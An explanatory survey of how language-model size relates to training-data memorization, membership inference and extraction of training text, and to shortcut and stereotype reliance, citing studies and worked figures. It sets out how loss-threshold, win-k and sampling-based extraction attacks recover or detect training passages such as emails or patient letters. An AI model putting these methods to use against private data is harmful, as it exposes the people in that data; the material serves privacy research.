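# How model size affects training-data leakage and reliance on stereotypes

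## Basic ideas of capacity, memorization and shortcuts

A machine-learning model's capacity is the amount of information it can store about its training data. Capacity affects a model's accuracy and may also affect two kinds of harm. A model can leak its training data, which matters when the data include medical letters or private messages. It can also rely on stereotypes and other misleading regularities instead of the evidence in its input. How these harms change with size matters in practice because small models are the ones people can run on their own machines.

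Lausanne University Hospital's rules on patient data prohibited the use of outside cloud services, and the researchers had three graphics cards with 72 GB of memory in total. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how useful six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters were for tasks such as translating and summarizing discharge letters. A hospital that trained such a model on its own letters would also want to know whether an outsider could extract them and whether the model would guess people's traits from their job titles. Similar questions apply to models on phones. Apple has on-device models of 3 billion and 20 billion parameters and says it trains them without private user data, so any leak would involve material such as web pages and licensed text.

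Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count is the usual stand-in for capacity, with some justification. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the amount of random data stored by small language-model-style networks grew roughly linearly with parameter count. "Small" is relative, since a model with 7 billion parameters is small compared with one of 32 billion but huge compared with one of 4 million.

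### Memorizing and generalizing

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position $t$. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining lowers this loss over a very large general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialized set, such as one hospital's letters. Image classifiers train in much the same way, with labels in place of next tokens.

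A model can lower its loss by generalizing, which means learning patterns that also hold in new data, or by memorizing, which means storing information about particular training examples beyond the patterns they share. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts the information a model contains about a specific dataset as "unintended memorization" and the information it contains about the process that produced the data as generalization.

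The boundary between memorization and general knowledge is blurry in practice. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continued a San Francisco address with a correct zip code. This is a kind of memorization, but if the zip code appears on many web pages, it is closer to general knowledge. Reproducing one person's phone number from a single page is a much clearer case of memorization.

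### Extraction and membership inference

Leakage is whatever an outsider can learn about the training data from the model. One of its two main forms is extraction, in which the model reproduces text it was trained on. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, and one of them begins "Anna Keller, born 3 May 1961, came to us with". An outsider types in that opening, and the model produces the rest of the letter word for word.

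In membership inference, which reveals less, the outsider already has a text and wants to decide whether it was in the training data. If Keller's letter has an average loss of 1.2 per token, while similar letters that the hospital never used have about 2.5, the outsider would guess that her letter was in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on letters from its cancer ward, that guess gives away her diagnosis even though the model hasn't output any training text.

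A model whose loss is much lower on training data than on new data (overfitting) has probably memorized some of its training data, but a model can also memorize when the gap is small. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from it verbatim. The model had stored only a minority of its training examples, too few to lower the average loss much.

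### Shortcuts and the groups they fail

Much of the vocabulary for misleading regularities comes from image classification, where the standard example is telling waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of each. In 950 of the 1,000 photographs, the bird appears in its usual habitat. The other 50 show 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A model that uses only the presence of water in the background classifies 95% of the photographs correctly.

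The link between background and label is a spurious correlation: it holds in these photographs but not in general. The bird itself is the core feature, the one that really determines the answer. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on the spurious correlation in place of the core feature. The 50 odd photographs are the minority groups, in which the correlation fails. To expose the shortcut, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, compute the error rate separately for each combination of bird and background and report the highest:

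$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} = \max_{g} \Pr(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{group } g).$$

This is the worst-group error. For the background rule it is 100%, against an average error of 5%.

Nothing built into training discourages such a rule, because the labels identify which photographs show waterbirds but not which features make a bird a waterbird. The rule can even reduce error on new data of the same kind as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this error and reliance on a spurious feature in a simplified mathematical setting. A developer who checks only average accuracy on such data may therefore prefer the model with the shortcut.

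The stereotype that nurses are women can work in the same way. For example, a model that summarizes staff notes might be given "Mr Olsen, the night nurse, finished the round at six." If it writes "she finished the round", it has inferred gender from "nurse" instead of "Mr". Here "Mr" is the core feature, "nurse" is the spurious feature, and notes about male nurses are the minority group. Sagawa and colleagues studied a similar case in images, using celebrity portraits in which blonde hair is correlated with being female.

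The analogy is loose in a couple of places. Most nurses are women, so the stereotype is true on average but wrong about Olsen. Other stereotypes are false, and a model picks them up because people keep writing them down. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws a similar distinction. It calls a spurious correlation "world-induced" if it exists outside the dataset, as when waterbirds spend more time on water, and "sampling-induced" if data collection created it, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The fit is imperfect, since a false belief that is common in writing is a fact about the world's text, not an accident of sampling. But the distinction shows that better sampling would remove the correlation between waterbirds and the signature, but not the one between nurses and women.

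Stereotypes also differ from image shortcuts in that the input may not determine an answer. A bird photograph always contains a bird, but a sentence about a nurse often contains no clue to the nurse's gender, and then the correct response is to leave the gender open. Stereotype reliance therefore means using a social group's assumed traits to reach an answer that the input does not support, whether or not the guess is right.

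### Two rival expectations

One line of reasoning, the shortage expectation, is that a smaller model trained on the same 1,000 photographs would learn the simple rule but not the exceptions, because it lacks the capacity for both. Water is easier to detect than birds, so the small model would rely on the background. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning from others' mistakes* that "models with limited capacity primarily learn to exploit biases in the dataset." They trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs in which pairs that share many words usually do follow. On test pairs built to share many words even though the second sentence does not follow, the model with 4 million parameters was right 0.44% of the time and the model with 110 million parameters 26.74%.

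The gap is large, though the bigger model still got almost three in four of those pairs wrong. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, found the same weakness in images. They proposed using very simple networks to detect shortcuts, on the grounds that such networks can learn little else. But when they gave handwritten digits colours that revealed the answer, a 56-layer network also relied on them, scoring 99.9% on coloured digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones. Smaller models, in turn, are not always limited to shortcuts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, hypothesized that the smaller of two models trained together would absorb the shallow patterns. Yet their small models, when trained alone, seem to have learned far more than those patterns.

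The opposite argument starts from an overparameterized model, one large enough to fit every training example, including those that break the pattern. Such a model can keep the simple rule and memorize the exceptions. Its training loss is then near zero, so nothing pushes it to use the bird instead. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added epicycles to account for planetary motions that didn't fit.

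Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large model may rely on the background, rather than learn the bird and memorize the exceptions, because training favours the solution with less to memorize. In the invented photographs, the background rule leaves 50 exceptions. Suppose the birds are often blurred or half hidden, so that a rule based on the bird gets 200 photographs wrong. The model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorizing its exceptions, but the background rule leaves fewer. For a simple linear model, they proved that a solution based on the shortcut needs weights whose squared size grows with the number of minority examples, while for a solution based on the core feature it grows with the size of the whole training set. The kind of training they analysed ends at the smallest weights that fit every example, so it arrives at the shortcut when exceptions are rare enough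 and the core feature is noisy enough.

Bayat and colleagues isolated the role of memorization in a small simulation. In 90% of the training examples, cows stood on grass and camels on sand, and the researchers made the background easier to learn than the animal. When the inputs contained nothing unique to each example, the model could not memorize them. It learned the background first, then shifted to the animal because that was the only way left to lower the loss. When the researchers added random detail to each example, the model used it to memorize the exceptions and kept relying on the background. They varied the inputs, not the parameter count, so the simulation is more direct evidence for the mechanism than for an effect of model size.

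Under the shortage expectation, worst-group error falls as models grow on a fixed dataset. Under the spare-capacity expectation, error on the minority groups falls to zero in training but rises, or at least stays high, on new photographs. Both predict more leakage from bigger models, which can store more of their training examples, but under the spare-capacity expectation the exceptions should be most at risk. Choosing a smaller model therefore improves privacy but increases stereotyping if shortage is the main effect, while it may reduce both problems if spare capacity is.

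Much of the disagreement depends on whether the small model lacks the capacity to learn the task or only the capacity to memorize exceptions. The 4-million-parameter model of Sanh and colleagues reached only 67% on ordinary MNLI pairs, against 84% for the larger one, so it may well have been too small to learn the task. The spare-capacity argument applies to a small model that can represent the core feature but cannot store the exceptions. Both effects could therefore occur as model size increases, with worst-group error falling at first and rising later. The training method matters too. Sagawa and colleagues found that smaller models did better on the worst group when training gave minority groups extra weight in the loss. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on that group, which is unsurprising if 50 photographs in 1,000 contribute little to the total loss.

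Model size may also make little difference to how much models rely on shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI sentence pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. Two versions of the language model OLMo 3, trained on the same data, kept similar shares, 68% at 7 billion parameters and 70% at 32 billion. On ANLI, which was designed to reduce superficial cues, they kept 14% and 19%. The choice of benchmark affected the share far more than model size did.

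### Trained small or made small

A developer can make a small model by training a network with few parameters, or by training a large one and then compressing it, for instance by deleting parameters (pruning) or storing each one less precisely (quantization). *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes how the company PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB so that it fits on a phone. Apple (2025) combined the two approaches in an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, trained to be stored at 2 bits per parameter. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* defines a small model as one that fits in 8 GB of memory after quantization, regardless of how many parameters it had in training.

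Whether a model was compressed from a larger one matters for both leakage and stereotyping. A compressed model learned at its full size, with that size's capacity to memorize, and what it stored may or may not survive compression. The losses may also be uneven. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that compression can leave an image classifier's overall accuracy almost unchanged while making it worse on infrequent kinds of example. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) examines pruning in medical imaging, where the infrequent examples are rare diseases, and likewise advises against judging a compressed model by its aggregate performance. This resembles the expected effect of a capacity shortage, except that the model loses exceptions after learning them.

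### Size relative to the data

Whether a model is short of capacity depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues trained models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size and found that the models memorized until their capacity was full, then memorized less and generalized more. They estimated that capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold roughly 0.7 GB, while its training set contained 40 GB of text. The comparison is rough because text compresses well, but GPT-2 clearly could not store most of the detail.

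A model that is far too small to memorize the web may still be large enough to memorize every patient letter that a hospital uses to fine-tune it. Ten thousand discharge letters of 2,000 words each take up about 120 MB as plain text. By the same arithmetic, a phone-sized model of 3 billion parameters could hold about 1.35 GB. Pretraining will already have used some of that capacity, and the figure doesn't predict how many letters would leak.

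## How many bits a language model can store

Morris and colleagues obtained the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on strings of random tokens. On ordinary text, a model can achieve a low loss by memorizing or by generalizing. Random strings rule out generalizing because one string doesn't help predict another, so a model that predicts its training strings better than chance must have stored something about them.

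### Turning loss into bits

The measurement relies on the fact that better predictions allow a text to be compressed into fewer bits. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to encode a text $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole text. This code length is the loss defined earlier, in base 2. Without a model, a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to encode. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, encoding it takes only one bit, so the model stores the other 10. A string of 64 such tokens takes 704 bits without a model, so a model that reduces this to 100 bits has memorized 604 bits.

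For data that do have patterns, the general patterns have to come out of the count. Morris and colleagues therefore define unintended memorization as

$$\mathrm{mem}_U = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat\Theta),$$

where $X$ is the training data, $\Theta$ is a reference model that stands for general knowledge, $\hat\Theta$ is the trained model, and $H$ is the number of bits needed to describe the data. The first term is the cost for someone who has only the reference model, and the second is the cost for someone who has both. For a single text, the estimate of the second term uses whichever model gives the shorter code, so memorization cannot come out negative. With random strings the reference is just the uniform distribution, at 11 bits per token in the example.

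Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total number of memorized bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. This capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across models of very different sizes. The capacity measurements used models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions of parameters is an extrapolation. The range in the paper's abstract, 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, covers all the experiments together, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model appears only in a later test of membership inference.

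Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the added precision evidently does not hold training data. (One caption in the paper credits a model of 6.86 million parameters with 23.9 MB of memorized data. The paper's own table gives about 25 million bits, or roughly 3 MB, so the caption probably confuses megabits with megabytes.)

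### When real text exceeds the capacity

Models trained on small sets of web text memorized most of the data, much as they did with random strings. Once the training set exceeded a model's capacity, memorization per example fell and the model began to generalize, because it had no room left for individual texts but could still lower its loss by learning patterns shared by many texts.

The preprint called this transition "grokking", a term for generalization that appears suddenly after a long period of memorizing. The abstract of the published version, *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), omits the term but still gives the estimate of 3.6 bits.

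Morris and colleagues found that models trained on more data than they could store memorized texts with rare words most. Many of these texts were passages in scripts such as Japanese or Chinese within a mostly English collection. General knowledge of English does little to compress such a passage, so memorizing it helps the model more.

### How firm the figure is

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string measurement on a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters. Training all the parameters gave 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the original result at 32-bit precision. They also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. LoRA adapters on the same model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Longer training raised the full model's result from 3.04 bits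 per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly.

The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the original figure.

The usual estimate is that a language model can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. The other attributes bring the total to nearly 50 bits per person. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could store the attributes of about 40 million such people.

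Storing 2 bits per parameter required 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, though the wording could vary between exposures. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Junk text had a larger effect. When it made up seven of every eight training tokens, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Real training data contain plenty of text not worth storing, so a model trained on them may hold far fewer facts than 2 bits per parameter implies. However, the facts that Allen-Zhu and Li counted were ones the model could use, for instance to answer a question about someone's birthday. This matters as much for privacy as word-for-word recall does, because a model that has never reproduced a patient's letter may still be able to state the diagnosis.

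Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the linear rule itself in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned the training settings too little. They trained one-layer models on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times. For each set, they looked for the narrowest model that recalled every fact. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The number of facts a model could recall grew exponentially with its width. Adding layers helped much less.

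Part of this disagreement is about which parameters to count. Basareh and colleagues report the parameters in a model's layers separately from its embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every entity and relation. In their experiments the table grew with the number of facts, while the parameters in the layers grew only as $(\log N)^2$ for $N$ facts. A parameter of fixed precision can hold only a fixed number of bits, so at the larger sizes the layers alone could not have held all those random facts, and much of the information must have been in the table. Total storage therefore still has a ceiling proportional to the total number of parameters. The criticism of short training is more serious, and the results of Tan and colleagues support it. The figure of 3.6 is best read as what ordinary training achieved in one setting, and longer training could exceed it.

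### From bits per parameter to bits per token

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters holds 3.6 billion bits, or 450 MB. Spread over a pretraining corpus of 500 billion tokens, that is

$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}}{500 \times 10^9 \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.007 \text{ bits per token}.$$

A page of 1,000 tokens would get 7 bits, enough to store two digits of a phone number. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the same model on 128 million tokens of private messages:

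$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}}{128 \times 10^6 \text{ tokens}} \approx 28 \text{ bits per token}.$$

A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 16 bits to encode, even if it is random. On this estimate, the model could store the whole fine-tuning set and have capacity left over, ignoring what it already stores from pretraining. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, so whether the true constant is 2 or 4 matters little here.

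These figures are upper limits, and a model can memorize far less. Morris and colleagues trained models for a very long time on random strings, where memorizing the strings was the only way to reduce the loss. On ordinary text, a model can also reduce the loss by generalizing.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million trained parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have held more than 4 million bits, but they measured only about 193 bits specific to those examples. This is an extreme case, since the model could already do most of the sums and had little need to store the answers.

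The result changed in another experiment with the same kind of adapter, where storage was the only option. The researchers hid random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, among ordinary questions about personnel records. Over three passes through the training data, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times.

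An average over the whole corpus would hide such cases. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so 3.6 billion bits are enough to store roughly 100 million phone numbers, ignoring the bits needed to link each one to a name. A model that had stored only those numbers would still average just 0.007 bits per token over its 500 billion training tokens. The average therefore can't be used to judge whether a particular phone number is safe, especially one that appears on many pages. Measuring how often models of different sizes output such passages requires extraction experiments.

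### A law for membership inference

Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well membership inference would work. Their attack is the simplest available, a threshold on the loss. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that really were members with the share of members that the attack flagged. In a balanced test, guessing by coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The fitted law is

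$$F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + c_1\,\sigma(c_2(r + c_3))\bigr),$$

with $c_1 = 1.34$, $c_2 = -0.034$ and $c_3 = -33.14$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $r$ is the size of the training set relative to the model's capacity. The paper prints this ratio the other way up, as capacity over data, but then the attack would work better on larger training sets. Data over capacity fits both the limits that the paper states and the predictions it makes from the law.

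On the scale that fits those predictions, $r$ is roughly 15 times the number of training tokens per parameter. At 7 tokens per parameter, $r$ is about 107, the curve gives $\sigma(-2.5) \approx 0.075$, and the predicted F1 is 0.55. The law predicts an F1 of 0.75 at about 3.2 tokens per parameter and 0.95 at about 0.8. Morris and colleagues tested all three predictions on models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The 0.55 and 0.95 predictions were close, but the 0.75 prediction, on the steep part of the curve, was less accurate, as the models scored 0.66 and 0.71.

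Developers usually pretrain models on at least 20 tokens per parameter and often on hundreds. At 20, the law already predicts a score of 0.5001, so the attack should fail on the average pretraining example. The billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 128 million tokens has only 0.128 tokens per parameter, and the law predicts an almost perfect score for it. But the law is based on models trained from scratch for a long time, so a short fine-tuning run would probably leak less.

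### Testing the law on pretrained models

Results from simple attacks fit the prediction for pretraining well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, tested six such attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. They took each model at a point late in its first pass through the data and counted the text before that point as members and the text after it as non-members. This avoids a common flaw in such tests, in which the two sets differ in date or topic and an attack can separate them by that difference alone.

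The researchers reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Chance is 0.5. Every attack scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 0.013. By that point the models had been trained on about 200 billion tokens, more than 70 per parameter even for the largest.

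Stronger attacks can do better than the law predicts. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 reference models for each attack, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how much its presence changes the loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, where the law predicts chance performance, their attacks reached AUCs of 0.55 to 0.70. The law therefore describes the limits of a loss threshold, which can miss evidence of membership that a model contains.

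The effect of model size in these experiments depended on the amount of data. When the training set grew in proportion to the model, there was no steady trend: AUC was 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million examples, larger models were consistently more exposed, as one would expect if leakage depends on capacity relative to data. Even so, the texts most exposed to membership inference were not easy to extract. For a model with 140 million parameters, an outsider would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing even the most extractable of them.

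In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single reading of a document affects a language model. They reran the final training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they randomly chose one to insert into the training data, then compared the result with the official model, whose training was otherwise the same. One exposure to a new document lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 0.0221 per token, or about 0.032 bits. If all 4 trillion tokens of the model's earlier training had left a trace of that size, the total would be about 130 billion bits, far more than a billion parameters can hold. Most traces must therefore fade, and documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end.

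With this small a trace, a loss threshold barely distinguished members from non-members, with an AUC of 0.519. An attacker who could compare against the official model would reach 0.767, but would still catch only 3.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Among scientific papers, the share caught at the same false-alarm rate rose quickly with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

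### Small models after fine-tuning

The law predicts high leakage from fine-tuning. *Win-k* (Arkhmammadova, Tamar and Gursoy, 2025) tested such leakage in eight models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model for two passes on Wikipedia text or one of two news collections, then ran attacks on 350 texts from the fine-tuning data and 350 texts outside it, each 32 tokens long. Existing attacks were generally weaker on smaller models, so the researchers designed one for small models.

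Win-k builds on an attack called min-k, which scores a text by its least probable tokens, since text outside the training data is more likely to contain tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. A small model's probabilities for single tokens are noisy, so a few outliers can determine the score. Win-k first averages over windows of several consecutive tokens, then scores the text by its lowest windows. The table gives AUCs for a plain loss threshold and for win-k on the four Pythia models.

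| Parameters | WikiText, loss | WikiText, win-k | AGNews, loss | AGNews, win-k | XSum, loss | XSum, win-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.834 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| 160 million | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.839 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| 410 million | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.932 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.958 | 0.955 |

Win-k adds a few points at most on these models, while going from 70 million to 1 billion parameters adds 15 to 26. The gap between small and large models is wider for an attacker who can tolerate few false alarms. On the Wikipedia text, with 1% of non-members wrongly flagged, win-k caught 7.1% of members in the smallest Pythia model and 70.3% in the largest. Both the size trend and the contrast with pretraining agree with the law. Before any fine-tuning, win-k scored close to chance on the 160-million-parameter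 model. But limiting the model to 70 million parameters gave only partial protection, since the attacks were still well above chance after two passes.

Parameter count did not reliably predict leakage across model families. On the Wikipedia text, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.602 against the 350-million-parameter MobileLLM, a model designed for phones, and 0.741 against the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Arkhmammadova and colleagues used the same number of passes and learning rate for both, so something other than size made the larger model leak less.

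## Extracting pretraining text from small and large models

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard measurement of how much training text models of different sizes output. The researchers tested four open GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825 GB public collection of books, web pages and computer code, so they could give each model the start of a passage from the training data and check whether it produced the rest.

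### Three trends in GPT-Neo

In the test, a model receives the opening of a passage and generates the next 50 tokens by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extractable only if all 50 tokens, about 127 characters of text, match the original.

Heavily repeated passages are so rare in the Pile that a random sample would contain almost none. Carlini and colleagues therefore built a sample of about 500,000 passages, spread roughly evenly across lengths from 50 to 500 tokens and across numbers of copies from two to about 900. Extraction rates on this sample are much higher than on the Pile as a whole, but comparisons between models are more precise.

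Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of extractable passages, and this log-linear trend fit the results for the four models almost perfectly. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the passages. At that slope, the smallest model would complete about 21% and the largest about 53%, or about 2.5 times as many passages for 48 times as many parameters. Carlini and colleagues report a two- to fivefold gap between larger and smaller models of the same family.

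Capacity in bits grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so this kind of leakage grows much more slowly than capacity. This may be partly because the smallest model already reproduces the easiest material. The passages that all four models completed were mostly code snippets and heavily duplicated text such as open-source licences.

Extraction also rose log-linearly with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the length of the opening given to the model. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. An outsider with one line of a document will therefore extract less than one with a page of it, and a test with short openings will miss much of what a model has stored.

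Larger models predict all text better, so they might complete more passages just by guessing well. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size to the GPT-Neo models but were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its rate did not grow with model size as GPT-Neo's did. Most of what it completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

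The trend also appeared in a random sample of the Pile, at much lower rates. With passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo model completed the ending 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the smallest and 2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. If one treats GPT-2's 2% as guessable and subtracts it, the largest model leaked about 2.5 times as much as the smallest, much as in the other sample.

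Size predicts leakage much less well across model families than within one. Carlini and colleagues found the same upward trend in OPT, a family of models from Meta, but the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, and its developers had removed duplicates. The researchers couldn't tell whether removing duplicates or the different mix of text explained the result. In a separate comparison of models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing duplicates cut extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have studied such trends much less in fine-tuned models.

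### What one greedy attempt misses

Greedy decoding gives the same output every time. In ordinary use, models often pick each token at random according to its probability, so an outsider who repeats a prompt gets several chances. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no test with the probability $p$ that a model outputs the exact continuation in one attempt. This is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, which the researchers can compute without generating any text. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

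$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

One example uses the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was also trained on the Pile. Each of the first 36 tokens of the true continuation was the model's most probable token, but the 37th was its second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token and diverged from the original, so the greedy test counts the passage as safe. With the correct 37th token, the model would have completed the passage. When each token was instead sampled at random from the 40 most probable, the model produced the exact passage with probability 0.162. At that rate, the chance of producing it at least once is 65% in six attempts and about 92% in 14.

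Hayes and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of real company correspondence in the Pile. The sampling rate in the table is the share of passages the model would eventually produce with unlimited attempts. This share has an upper limit because this kind of sampling picks only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the model can never produce a passage that requires any other token. The sampling rate for the 1-billion-parameter model is the original result as listed in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which replicated it.

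| Pythia model | Greedy decoding | Unlimited sampling | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.76% | 5.27% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.30% | 9.04% | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 12 billion | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13.0 | 5.2 |

Greedy decoding misses more passages in the largest model (13 in every 100) than in the smallest (4.5), probably because a larger model has partly learned many more passages, including ones where it goes wrong at only a token or two. The missed passages also take fewer attempts to extract from a larger model. When a passage counted as extractable only if it had a 90% chance of appearing, the 1-billion-parameter model needed 150 attempts per passage to exceed its greedy rate, while the 12-billion-parameter model needed 40.

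In relative terms, however, the largest model leaks four times as much as the smallest under greedy decoding but only three times as much with unlimited sampling. A developer who relied on greedy tests would underestimate how much both models leak and overestimate how much protection the smaller one offers against a very persistent attacker.

With enough attempts, a model could also produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this on emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. Even with very many attempts, less than 1% of the unseen emails had a 10% chance of appearing, compared with more than 5% of the training emails. Luck therefore explains little of the leakage at the 10% level. The 9.04% for unlimited sampling includes passages with much smaller probabilities, and the model could have produced more of those by luck.

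Both tests still require an exact match, so a continuation with one changed word counts as a failure even if it reveals someone's address. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, this raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 0.85.

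Outsiders often don't have the opening of a training document to use as a prompt. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted the distinct 50-token sequences that also occurred in its training data. Pythia produced about 811,000 such sequences at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.28 million at 6.9 billion. GPT-Neo produced 365,000 at 1.3 billion parameters and 591,000 at 6 billion. In both families, a model about five times as large produced about 1.6 times as many of these sequences.

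On these figures, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters leaked more than the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion. When Nasr and colleagues generated far more text, the order reversed, because the smaller model began to repeat sequences it had already produced. A test with few queries mostly measures how often a model outputs training text, and is a weaker measure of how much it has stored.

### Memorized text and common text

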